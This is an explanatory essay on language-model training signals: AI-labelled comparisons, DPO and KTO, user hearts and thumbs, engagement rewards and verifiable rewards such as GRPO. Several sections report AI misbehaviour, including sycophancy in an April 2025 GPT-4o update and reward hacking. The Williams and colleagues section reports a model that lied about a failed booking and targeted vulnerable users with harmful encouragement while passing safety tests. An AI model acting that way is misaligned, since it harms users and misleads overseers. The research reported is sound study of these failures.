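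Anthropic kept human labels for helpfulness, and price probably didn't drive its switch to AI labels for harmlessness. The earlier project had used about 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. At a dollar each, those would have cost about $44,000, which is not much for a company training large language models. AI labels also meant that crowdworkers no longer had to read upsetting replies, and that Anthropic could change its policy by rewriting a principle and running the labelling again.

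For everyone else, the price mattered a great deal. Lee and colleagues cite an estimate of $0.67 for a human preference label and put their own scoring with GPT-4o at about $0.005 per example. The two are not quite equivalent, because in their setup GPT-4o writes a reference answer and software then measures how closely other answers resemble it. At those prices, 340,000 human labels would cost about $228,000, which is more than most university groups can afford, while the same number of machine scores would cost about $1,700, which a doctoral student might be able to find.

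Two projects from 2023 helped AI labels gain acceptance. Dubois and colleagues built AlpacaFarm, a simulator that lets researchers test methods for learning from human feedback without hiring people to provide it. Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google compared RLAIF directly with RLHF. Cui and colleagues cite that comparison as evidence that AI feedback could beat human feedback on some tasks.

To measure how well GPT-4 agreed with people, three students also judged 400 pairs of answers. They could call a tie, so random guessing would give 33% agreement. Any two students agreed on 55% to 58% of the pairs. GPT-4 agreed with each student about 60% of the time, and with the majority of the three 69% of the time. A majority vote cancels out some individual mistakes, so the higher figure suggests that much of the disagreement came from noise in the students' judgments.

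GPT-4 did less well on reasoning tasks, which here included code, mathematics and logic. Its judgments differed from the students', and when an expert worked out which answers were correct, the results came close to the students' judgments. The sample was small, but the result fits later findings that Lambert summarises. On broad tests that include reasoning, the best mix of human and AI labels seems to come from sending a set of difficult examples to people and most of the rest to a model.

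*UltraFeedback* also tested reward models on four sets of human judgements that other groups had collected. A model trained only on GPT-4's scores predicted those judgements correctly 66.8% of the time, and adding three public human datasets to its training data raised this to 71.0%. However, three of the four test sets came from the same collections as the added data. On the fourth, WebGPT, the human data made almost no difference (65.2% against 65.1%). The human labels may have helped the model predict the habits of particular annotator pools more than what people like in general.

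### What the labelling model passes on

Lambert's rule of thumb is that AI labels have less noise than human labels but more bias. As with clicks, collecting more labels averages out random errors but not shared ones. Low prices therefore help mainly with noise, which is the smaller problem for AI labels.

GPT-4 favours longer answers, and language models tend to prefer text that resembles their own. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 was one of the 17 models that wrote answers, so it sometimes graded its own answers. Cui and colleagues mixed strong and weak models from the same family, so that a style would not always go with high quality, and had GPT-4 score all four answers to a prompt together against written criteria. Those steps make the scores more consistent, but they can't remove a preference that GPT-4 applies to every answer.

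A benchmark will not reveal such a preference if its judge shares it. GPT-4 labelled the training data for Cui and colleagues' chatbot and then judged the chatbot's answers against those of other models. To check the verdicts, the team gave 266 of the pairs to people and to Claude 3, an Anthropic model:

| Judge | AlpacaEval | Evol-Instruct | UltraChat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% | 67.3% |
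| Claude 3 | 95.1% | 59.6% | 73.5% | 76.1% |
| People | 78.5% | 68.1% | 46.3% | 64.3% |

Each figure is the share of comparisons that the new chatbot won. The averages for GPT-4 and for people are close, which is reassuring about the overall result, but on individual tests their figures differ by as much as 15 points, and not always in the same direction. A second AI judge, Claude 3, is not a good substitute for people here either, since its figures were further from people's than GPT-4's were on two of the three tests.

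### Fixed answers and fresh ones

The answers in a public dataset come from other models, often older ones, but comparisons work best when the answers come from the model being trained. This is less of a problem for RLHF than for DPO, because in RLHF the model keeps generating new answers for the reward model to score. The reward model can still go out of date, however.

Anthropic had reported the benefit of fresh data in the 2022 paper that introduced HH-RLHF. For about five weeks, the team updated its models roughly once a week and collected another 22,000 helpfulness comparisons on the latest versions' responses. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the models trained this way. The crowdworkers had probably improved over the project too, which complicates the comparison, but the team also ran a controlled test that held the amount of data constant and took it to support the same conclusion.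 Researchers who treated HH-RLHF as a fixed dataset therefore left out the repeated data collection that its creators had found useful.

Several later studies compared DPO directly with reinforcement learning, some of them on controlled data. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning performed better, though DPO was only "a hair behind". One suspected cause is that DPO trains on answers collected before training, which may no longer resemble what the model writes. Another is that DPO tends to make both the preferred and the rejected answer less likely. The gap is small enough that many developers accept it in exchange for simpler training.

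Online versions of DPO close part of the gap by collecting labels during training on new answers from the current model. Cheap labels make the most difference here, because the old answers no longer match the model and the developer has to pay for new labels in each run. Labelling 100,000 new comparisons would cost $67,000 at the human price above and $500 at the machine price. People would also be too slow to label answers in the middle of training.

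Open recipes have since diverged. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained Tülu 3 on about a million pairs, with some of the answers coming from the model being trained. In 2025 Ai2, for Olmo 3, and Hugging Face, for SmolLM 3, independently tried a cheaper method. They took the chosen answer from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected one from Qwen 3 0.6B, which is about fifty times smaller. Delta learning, the theory behind this method, is that the difference between the two answers matters more than which models wrote them. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Lee and colleagues, who got the most from prompts whose answers were of similar quality and generally the least from those whose answers differed widely. The studies used different models and data, and nobody seems to have settled the question.

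### Whether cheap labels kept the pair

Developers kept using pairs after AI feedback made richer labels cheap, which suggests that price was not their reason for using pairs. Having a language model write a score or a critique costs about as little as having it pick the better answer. UltraFeedback included both scores and critiques from the beginning. For each prompt it holds 16 scores, which could carry up to 37 bits, and four written critiques. To prepare it for DPO, developers usually pair the highest-rated answer with a random lower-rated one and discard the rest, which leaves at most one bit.

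The Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 data go further, because nobody has to compare the two answers. The size of the model that wrote each answer serves as its label. The developers still arranged the text as chosen and rejected answers, since DPO takes that as input. Cheap labels therefore seem to have helped make paired answers the standard format for some years, and DPO kept them standard. Methods for other formats existed, such as KTO, which learns from thumbs-up or thumbs-down reactions to single answers, but they attracted much less work.

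Some developers still use pairs labelled by people. NVIDIA trains its Nemotron models on a mixture of AI feedback and human preferences bought through Scale AI. It has published some of the human data as HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference, the largest recent releases of this kind. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Outside groups that want to study how human labels affect a current model still have to buy their own labels or use partial releases.

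The newest open recipes depend less on pairs. Much of the training now uses automatic checks, or has a language model grade answers against a written list of criteria. Another technique that spread in 2026 is multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Developers first train several specialist models, for example one for mathematics and one for coding. The final model then writes its own answers, and a specialist rates every token by the difference between two log-probabilities:

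log(specialist's probability of the token) − log(final model's probability of the token)

If the specialist gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the final model gives it 0.3, the rating is log 2 ≈ 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4, the rating is −1.39, and training makes the token less likely. An answer of 300 tokens gets 300 ratings instead of a single win or loss. Human annotators could not supply these ratings, because people can't state the probability with which they would have written each word. Xiaomi was the first to document the technique in its current form, for MiMo-V2-Flash. Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra were later trained with it, using nine or more specialists each.

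## Thumbs, hearts and continued chats as training signals

Users of every popular chatbot give its developer free judgements when they tap a thumbs-up or a heart, ask for a different answer, or simply keep chatting. Social platforms rank posts mainly by signals like these. Companies training chatbots have usually relied on comparison labels instead, which cost a dollar or more each when people supply them, so price alone did not decide the method. Several companies and research groups have tried the free signals since 2023, and their results help explain why comparison labels remained the usual choice.

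### Learning from one answer at a time

One technical obstacle was that a thumbs-up applies to a single answer, while DPO and the usual reward models learn from two answers to the same prompt. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed a method that needs only a label of good or bad for each answer. They expected such labels to be weaker than comparisons but "more abundant, cheaper, and faster to collect", so that quantity could make up for quality.

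KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) compares each answer with a reference point, rather than with another answer as DPO does. The idea comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gambles. In this theory, people see an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and they give losses more weight than gains of the same size.

KTO starts from a quantity that also appears in DPO, the change in an answer's log-probability since training began:

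*r* = log[ π(*y*|*x*) / π_ref(*y*|*x*) ]

The reference point *z*₀ is the average of *r* over the answers the model now writes, so it measures how far the model as a whole has moved. Each answer then has a value *v*:

*v* = *λ*_D × *σ*(*β*(*r* − *z*₀)) if the label is good

*v* = *λ*_U × *σ*(*β*(*z*₀ − *r*)) if the label is bad

loss = average of (*λ* − *v*)

Here *σ* is the logistic function, *β* controls how quickly the value levels off, and *λ* is whichever of the two weights applies. Training lowers the loss by raising good answers above the reference point and pushing bad ones below it.

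Suppose training has raised the log-probability of an answer from −80 to −77, so *r* is 3, and that *z*₀ is 1, *β* is 0.1 and both weights are 1. If the user liked the answer, its value is *σ*(0.1 × (3 − 1)) = *σ*(0.2) ≈ 0.55 and its loss is 0.45. A change that increases *r* for everything the model writes would also raise *z*₀, and the loss would not fall, so the model has to learn what distinguishes the answers people liked.

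Calculating *z*₀ exactly would require generating new answers throughout training, which is slow. KTO estimates it by pairing each prompt in a batch with the answer to a different prompt and averaging *r* over these mismatched pairs. If the average is negative, KTO uses zero.

This loss is robust to careless labels. The weight of each update is *β* × *σ* × (1 − *σ*), which is largest near the reference point and shrinks on either side. If a user likes an answer whose *r* is 50 below *z*₀, the weight is only about 0.0007. DPO would give a weight of 0.099, close to its maximum, to a pair ranked wrongly by the same margin. KTO therefore gives almost no weight to labels that contradict what the model has learned. That helps when the labels are accidental taps, but it can also discard difficult examples that the model needs.

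In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO did as well as DPO or better. A model trained with KTO on UltraFeedback solved 53.5% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark, compared with 40.0% for one trained with DPO. On two of three other benchmarks, the difference was less than a point. KTO still reached 50.0% on GSM8K when trained on only one answer from each pair, which halved its data.

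However, Ethayarajh and colleagues got these labels by splitting existing comparisons, marking each preferred answer as good and each rejected one as bad. None came from users tapping a button, and whoever judged the answers had usually seen more than one. The experiments show that a method can learn from single labels, but they reveal little about the quality of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

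*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) measured how much accuracy a reward model loses when it learns from labels on single answers instead of comparisons. The team kept one random answer from each pair in Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and trained a reward model to predict whether it was the preferred one. On new pairs, this model was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on the full comparisons, and the gap narrowed as the amount of training data grew. Researchers have also used KTO for other purposes. *MR-Align* (2025), which aims to make reasoning models more factual, uses KTO's single-answer labels partly because they work with unequal numbers of good and bad examples. Developers have had a workable way to learn from thumbs since 2024, so the lack of a method cannot explain why so few rely on them.

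### How many messages a heart takes

Han and colleagues wanted to train Meta's general assistant, Meta AI, on the hearts that users can leave by pressing and holding an answer. They chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were more strongly linked with retention. If a new user gave hearts to a 10-percentage-point larger share of answers on the first day, their odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% higher for thumbs-up. These are correlations, and people who already like a product may be more likely both to leave hearts and to come back.

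Only about 0.1% of the assistant's messages get a heart. The team trained a classifier on a million examples, 100,000 of them with hearts. If each of those 100,000 came from a different heart, collecting them took about 100,000 / 0.001 = 100 million messages. A service that sends 100 million messages a day could collect them in a day, but one that sends 10,000 would need about 27 years. The smaller company could instead buy 100,000 comparisons for $100,000, at a dollar each, so for most developers hearts are harder to get than paid labels.

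Most of those messages also provide very little information. When one answer in a thousand gets a heart, learning whether a particular answer got one provides about 0.011 bits on average, so it takes roughly 88 answers to match the one-bit maximum of a single comparison. An answer without a heart may still have been excellent.

The classifier, which the team called P[Love], estimates the probability that an answer will get a heart. Given one answer that had a heart and one that did not, it scored the first higher 85% of the time. The team then tested whether the classifier could predict how users would react to a new model. They had ten versions of the assistant answer the same 10,000 prompts, and found a correlation of 0.95 between each version's average score and the change in hearts when real users tried it.

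This result is useful to a company deciding what to release, although ten models from one developer are a small sample. Averaging over 10,000 prompts largely cancels out errors on individual answers. But Meta had not trained any of the ten models to earn hearts, and a score that predicts hearts well for such models can become misleading once developers train a model to raise that score.

### What happened when Meta trained on hearts

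Han and colleagues next trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used a reward model for helpfulness, weighted 0.7, and one for safety, weighted 0.3, both trained on annotators' comparisons. The versions differed only in the weight they gave to predicted hearts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts in live test | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Answers containing "bye" |
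|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The larger gain in hearts is solid, but the smaller one is uncertain. Each version answered about a million prompts, so the baseline would have received around 1,000 hearts and the middle version about 97 more. The 95% confidence interval for that increase runs from 0.7% to 19%. Hearts are so rare that even a company of Meta's size needs a very large test to measure them.

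The team puts the loss of helpfulness at 4% for the middle version and 16% for the strongest. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so differences in score are more informative than percentages. The strongest version's score fell by 0.25 on average. If every answer's score fell by that amount, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that the baseline's answer would win about 56% of comparisons. The equivalent figure for the middle version is about 52%. These losses are modest, but presumably they would have been larger if annotators' comparisons hadn't still made up most of the reward in both cases.

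Reading the answers showed more clearly what users had rewarded. The models had become more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. People often leave a heart to close a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. The models learned to say goodbye, ending some answers with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, the strongest version kept replying with farewells.

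P[Love] was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so the team considered it useful mainly for tone. Users rarely leave a heart when a chatbot refuses a request, even if refusing is right. Filtering out such examples helped only slightly, and the team relied on the separate safety reward to counter the problem. Collecting another 100 million messages would not fix it, because the new hearts would have the same bias towards answers that comply.

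### Rewarding longer conversations

Continued chats are a much more plentiful signal than hearts, because every answer can be labeled by whether the chat continued after it. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used this signal in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. They worked with Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. They wanted to avoid paying contractors to rank tens of thousands of answers, which they considered slow and expensive. They also doubted that annotators could easily judge how engaging an answer was.

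The simplest of their labels marked an answer as good if the user replied and bad if the conversation ended. Another marked an answer as bad if the user asked the chatbot to try again. A third used star ratings, which the app requested for 5% of answers. The team trained reward models on these labels but left the chatbot unchanged. For each message, the chatbot wrote four answers and the app showed the one with the highest reward-model score.

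In one thirty-day test, separate groups of new users got reward models trained to predict different events. Each change is relative to a chatbot without a reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chat continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

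The model that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on retention. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the gap between 12.1% and 24.7% is unlikely to be due to chance. Someone may keep typing because an answer was annoying or incomplete. Asking for another answer is a clearer sign of dissatisfaction, and it costs Chai no more to record. Choosing well among free signals mattered a great deal, as it did when YouTube moved from clicks to watch time.

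Star ratings helped less. Users gave four stars, the maximum, to 84% of the answers they rated, which left few low ratings to learn from. A reward model trained to predict four-star answers lengthened conversations by 1.2%, less than its margin of error. One trained to predict answers with three or more stars lengthened them by 9.8%, apparently because avoiding bad answers matters more than finding perfect ones.

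Chai also found that ten times as many training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a reward model ten times as large added about 5. Plentiful free data was therefore an advantage for lengthening conversations. But the paper did not examine whether the longer conversations were good for users. Chai equated captivating answers with good ones, much as developers of music recommenders had done with listening time.

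### Why Meta kept paying annotators

Meta runs a similar service on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, where people create AI characters and chat with them. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind it, developed between January 2024 and April 2025. The team's goal was engagement, which they measured by breadth, meaning how regularly people used the characters over a week, and depth, meaning how much the characters were used among those who used them at all. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved on the model they were tested against, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

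Meta's main reward came from a Bradley-Terry model trained on comparisons by paid annotators, who chose the more engaging of two answers. Meta wanted engagement and had millions of users, so it could have trained directly on their behavior. Nie and colleagues explain that they could control the quality and mix of the comparisons, whereas user signals remained noisy even after extensive filtering.

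The team tested the free signals by training models to predict whether a user would continue the chat within ten minutes, leave a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, or write a comment. Continuing and thumbs-up agreed well with the annotators' reward model about which versions were better. But the team decided that four biases made user signals unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning.

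One problem with these reactions is delay. Users often leave no reaction when a chatbot asks a clarifying question, then give the final answer a thumbs-up. A model trained on thumbs therefore learns to write long answers instead of asking. Users also tend to react at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common. This habit produced the farewells in Meta AI.

The other two biases come from the rest of the conversation. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can predict reactions well from the type of conversation while ignoring the quality of the answer. It can also rely on how satisfied the user seemed in earlier turns.

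Version 12's breadth was almost unchanged and its depth fell by 2.9%, even though the team's reward model for user traffic had scored it above the previous version 70.7% of the time. The reward model for internal traffic did so only 43.7% of the time, and emoji use had risen sharply. Nie and colleagues concluded that the chatbot had overfitted the user-traffic reward model, and they now aim to keep such win rates below 65%. They cite the failure as a reason not to train directly on user signals, but they don't make clear what part those signals played in version 12. The four biases are better evidence against training directly on reactions.

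Meta now predicts whether users will give a thumbs-up or continue the chat, and uses these predictions only to help rank candidate training answers. Existing models write several answers to a user's message, and the top-ranked one becomes an example for the next version to imitate. This limits the harm a biased score can do, because the score only affects which of the existing models' answers is selected. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, each update changes what the model writes next, so small errors in the reward can build up over thousands of steps.

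Free data remained useful in other ways. User messages supplied the training prompts, and recent ones worked best. In one live test, training on prompts from the latest version's traffic produced 10.6% more depth than training on prompts from older versions. The team also still measured success mainly by live engagement, so user behaviour influenced which changes it kept, even though annotators supplied most of the reward.

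This is among the clearest evidence against the simple view that data cost determined which methods became standard. Meta had a huge number of free reactions and models that could predict them, but it still paid for comparisons because they served its commercial goal better. Chai had made the opposite choice in 2023 and said the expense of annotation was one reason. Two companies can't establish a pattern, but the contrast fits the idea that cost matters most to developers with small budgets.

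*CharacterFlywheel* is also the most detailed recent account of how a large company uses reactions, though it was published in March 2026 and covers models only up to April 2025. Nie and colleagues still describe how to use user signals effectively in reinforcement learning as an open research question.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI gave thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings a more direct role in training, and the result was a well-known failure. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to reduce the problem, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

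According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company also said that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift towards them.

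OpenAI's account doesn't establish that thumbs caused the episode, or how much they contributed to it. OpenAI called the account an "early assessment" and published it a week after the update finished rolling out. It did not report a version trained with the other changes but without the thumbs, or how much weight the thumbs had. It also said that memory could make sycophancy worse in some cases. Thumbs are still a plausible cause, since Han and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they added hearts to an existing reward.

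Free signals also contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The company had tried it on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how they used the product. These users seemed to like it. OpenAI's other tests also looked good, but none specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users.

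When developers use the same kind of feedback to train and test a model, the tests are likely to miss the flaws that the feedback encourages. A user who enjoys being agreed with will give agreeable answers a thumbs-up during both training and testing. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user tests look good. It did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it still considered often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

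Paid annotators also favour answers that agree with the user, so their comparisons have this bias too. But an annotator usually judges an answer to someone else's question, while a user who asks whether to quit their job has a personal reason to prefer an answer that praises the plan.

### How a model can learn to target vulnerable users

Users also tell a chatbot about themselves, which lets it adapt to the person giving the feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the possible effects of this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small, safety-trained model, with repeated rounds of KTO. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings.

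In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of the trip. In another, users wanted support for something harmful, such as going back to drugs, and rewarded the chatbot for giving it. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to encourage them.

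It is unsurprising that a model learns to do harm when every user rewards it. In the more worrying experiment, only 2% of users in the therapy setting were vulnerable in this way. The chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Encouraging everyone would have gained good ratings from the 2% but lost them from many of the other users. Treating the two groups differently earned better ratings overall than encouraging everyone or giving everyone appropriate advice.

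Averages can hide a model's targeting of vulnerable users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained when 2% of the users giving feedback were vulnerable. A company that looked only at average satisfaction would see an improvement. Annotators are harder to target because the model usually has no information about them, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

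Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed in safety data, including Anthropic's HH-RLHF, but this did little, even at up to 75% of the training data. It improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and became more likely to steer people away from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect.

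These experiments show that ordinary training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it would happen with real users. The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble, and they call one of them unrealistic. Their descriptions of vulnerable users also hinted that these users were gullible, although the researchers report that the result held without the hint. Testing real people would have been costly and, in these settings, ethically difficult. Real feedback may be more mixed and contain fewer opportunities to exploit, but the most vulnerable 2% of a service's 100 million users would still be 2 million people.

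### What users write next

A thumbs-down doesn't show what was wrong with a response, but users often explain it in their next message. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, examined WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o sort users' messages and found that 26.5% asked for another attempt and gave some feedback, such as a correction or a request for more detail. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages asked for another attempt and gave feedback.

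Written feedback of this sort is far more common than hearts, even allowing for differences between the two services. It is also more informative, because the messages averaged 272 characters, enough for a user to say that an answer should include statistics or that the code failed on the second line. But a follow-up doesn't always mean that the first answer was bad, because people also refine their requests after seeing a reasonable attempt.

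Jin and colleagues turned these messages into comparisons. A model revised its answer in light of the user's reply, and the revision became the preferred answer and the original the rejected one. They then trained with DPO, adding a summary of what each user seemed to like, based on past conversations. For requests with no follow-up, the model generated 64 answers, and a reward model given the user's summary picked the best and the worst.

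Both methods beat the baselines at following instructions and adapting to individual users. In a separate experiment, training on rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. But the users in that experiment were simulated, because no public collection of real conversations covered complex reasoning. The simulated users pointed to errors that human annotators had already marked in a mathematics dataset, so the gain depended on deliberately produced labels.

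Jin and colleagues also had to filter the data they drew from real messages. They discarded any rewrite that an existing reward model scored below the original, partly to guard against harmful follow-ups, and found quality filtering essential. Their approach gets more information from free conversations than counting hearts does, but it still converts the conversations into pairs and uses a reward model to filter them.

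## Automatic checks and the move to verifiable rewards

A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with an answer key, or run a piece of code against its tests, without an annotator. Rewards computed this way are called verifiable rewards, and they have become central to training language models since late 2024. This move only partly supports the data-cost account. Developers did adopt a method whose labels are almost free, but those labels had been free for years before the move, and developers now pay heavily for problems to check.

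### From an answer key to a reward

Training on verifiable rewards repeats three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

The best-known algorithm for the third step is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It gives each answer an advantage *A*, which measures how well the answer did compared with the others in its group:

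*A* = (the answer's reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. If three of the four were right, each right answer would get only 0.58, so a right answer changes the model more when right answers are rare.

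GRPO then adjusts the model to increase this quantity, averaged over the group:

min( *ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) × *A* ) − *β* × drift

Here *ρ* is the answer's probability under the model being trained, divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function keeps *ρ* between 1 − *ε* and 1 + *ε*, so once a right answer has become 1 + *ε* times as likely, raising its probability further does not increase the objective until the model writes new answers. The last term is the usual RLHF penalty for moving away from a reference model.

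An older algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), does the same job but trains a second model, about as large as the first, to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computing. In DeepSeek's own comparison on mathematics problems, carefully tuned PPO came close to GRPO, so much of GRPO's appeal lies in these savings.

### Tülu 3 and DeepSeek-R1

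*Tulu 3* (2024), the paper on Ai2's open model, named the approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The team used 29,946 prompts, about half of them from the public training sets of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The rest were instructions with a constraint that a program can check. The team ran RLVR with PPO as the last stage of training, after imitation and DPO.

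The gains were small and mostly confined to the tasks the program checked. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH and from 81.1% to 82.4% on an instruction-following test. Its average over twelve benchmarks rose by 0.4 points, and its safety score fell from 87.2% to 85.5%. The 70-billion-parameter model improved less. The team also found that the automatic checks worked better alone than combined with a reward model's scores.

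In January 2025 DeepSeek used the same idea on a far larger scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes a first model, R1-Zero, that learned to reason without demonstrations. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only learned to predict text, and rewarded it for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

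DeepSeek's collection of checkable problems contained 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in competitive programming, 8,000 software bugs to fix, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 answers per problem, or about 5.3 million answers. Human labels would have cost $5.3 million at a dollar each. DeepSeek estimates that the computing for R1-Zero cost $202,000, or about four cents per answer, assuming $2 per GPU-hour. That estimate excludes the cost of building V3-Base.

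A reward model could also have scored 5.3 million answers cheaply, so the price of labels doesn't explain why DeepSeek avoided one for reasoning tasks. Guo and colleagues give two other reasons. The first is that they had seen models exploit reward models during long training runs. In one case they document, the score from a helpfulness reward model kept rising while the model being trained got worse at programming problems. The second is that retraining the reward model to keep up takes computing and complicates the work. The first reason concerns the method's merit, and the second concerns the cost of computing rather than of data.

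### Why free checks waited for better models

Free labels alone were not enough to make RLVR standard, since it caught on about three years after they became available. GSM8K and MATH both date from 2021, the year before InstructGPT. Anyone could have trained on their answer keys then, and some researchers did. *Tulu 3* describes RLVR as a simplified form of earlier methods in which models learned from their own correct solutions.

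The formula for the advantage suggests why it did not. When every answer in a group is wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. If all problems were equally hard, a model that solves 15.6% of them, as V3-Base did on AIME, would get at least one right answer in 93% of groups of 16, while a model that solves one in a thousand would do so in only 1.6% of groups. Almost all the computing for the weaker model would be wasted.

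So a free check is little use for training until the model can sometimes pass it. Guo and colleagues credit V3-Base's ability to the large amount of mathematics and code in its training text, and they acknowledge that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. AI feedback likewise became useful for training only when the models producing the labels were good enough. Both kinds of feedback were cheap before the methods that used them spread, which counts against explaining the spread by data cost alone, though free checks were still necessary for training on this scale.

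Research followed quickly once the recipe worked. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) lists ten papers that adjust GRPO, some to make training more stable and others to choose problems and answers more efficiently. As with DPO, public data has probably encouraged researchers to work on the algorithm.

### What the checks leave out

R1-Zero was good at mathematics but awkward to use. It mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was weak at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in stages, alternating imitation with reinforcement learning. The scores at each stage give a rough idea of what each kind of data taught the model:

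| Stage | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, automatic checks only | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| R1 after imitating a few thousand worked solutions | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable problems | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| After imitating about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| After reinforcement learning with checks and reward models | 79.8% | 87.6% |

The checks in the third row added 15 points in mathematics but fewer than six on AlpacaEval, which a language model scores. The last stage improved AlpacaEval more than mathematics. Its reward model for helpfulness was trained on 66,000 comparisons labelled by DeepSeek-V3, so R1 still depended on comparison labels for everything a program could not check. DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them led to reward hacking.

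Even within technical subjects, DeepSeek trained more on tasks that were easy to check. Its mathematics set excluded proofs because they were hard to mark. Tests for software engineering tasks took so long to run that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on them. R1 had a rating of 2029 on Codeforces, a programming contest site, compared with 1134 for the earlier chatbot DeepSeek-V3. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software bugs, R1 solved 49.2%, compared with 42.0% for V3.

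Advice is even harder to check automatically, because nobody has an answer key for whether someone with a three-day headache should see a doctor tonight. A program that looked for the words "see a doctor" would reward a model for always writing them. Guo and colleagues say that dependable rewards are difficult to build for tasks such as writing. For tasks without a reliable signal, they had people annotate examples for the model to imitate and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

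It is hard to tell how far this imbalance persists in the leading commercial models. Lambert says that by 2026 models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training, but their developers have not released full details. Open recipes still combine automatic checks with other signals.

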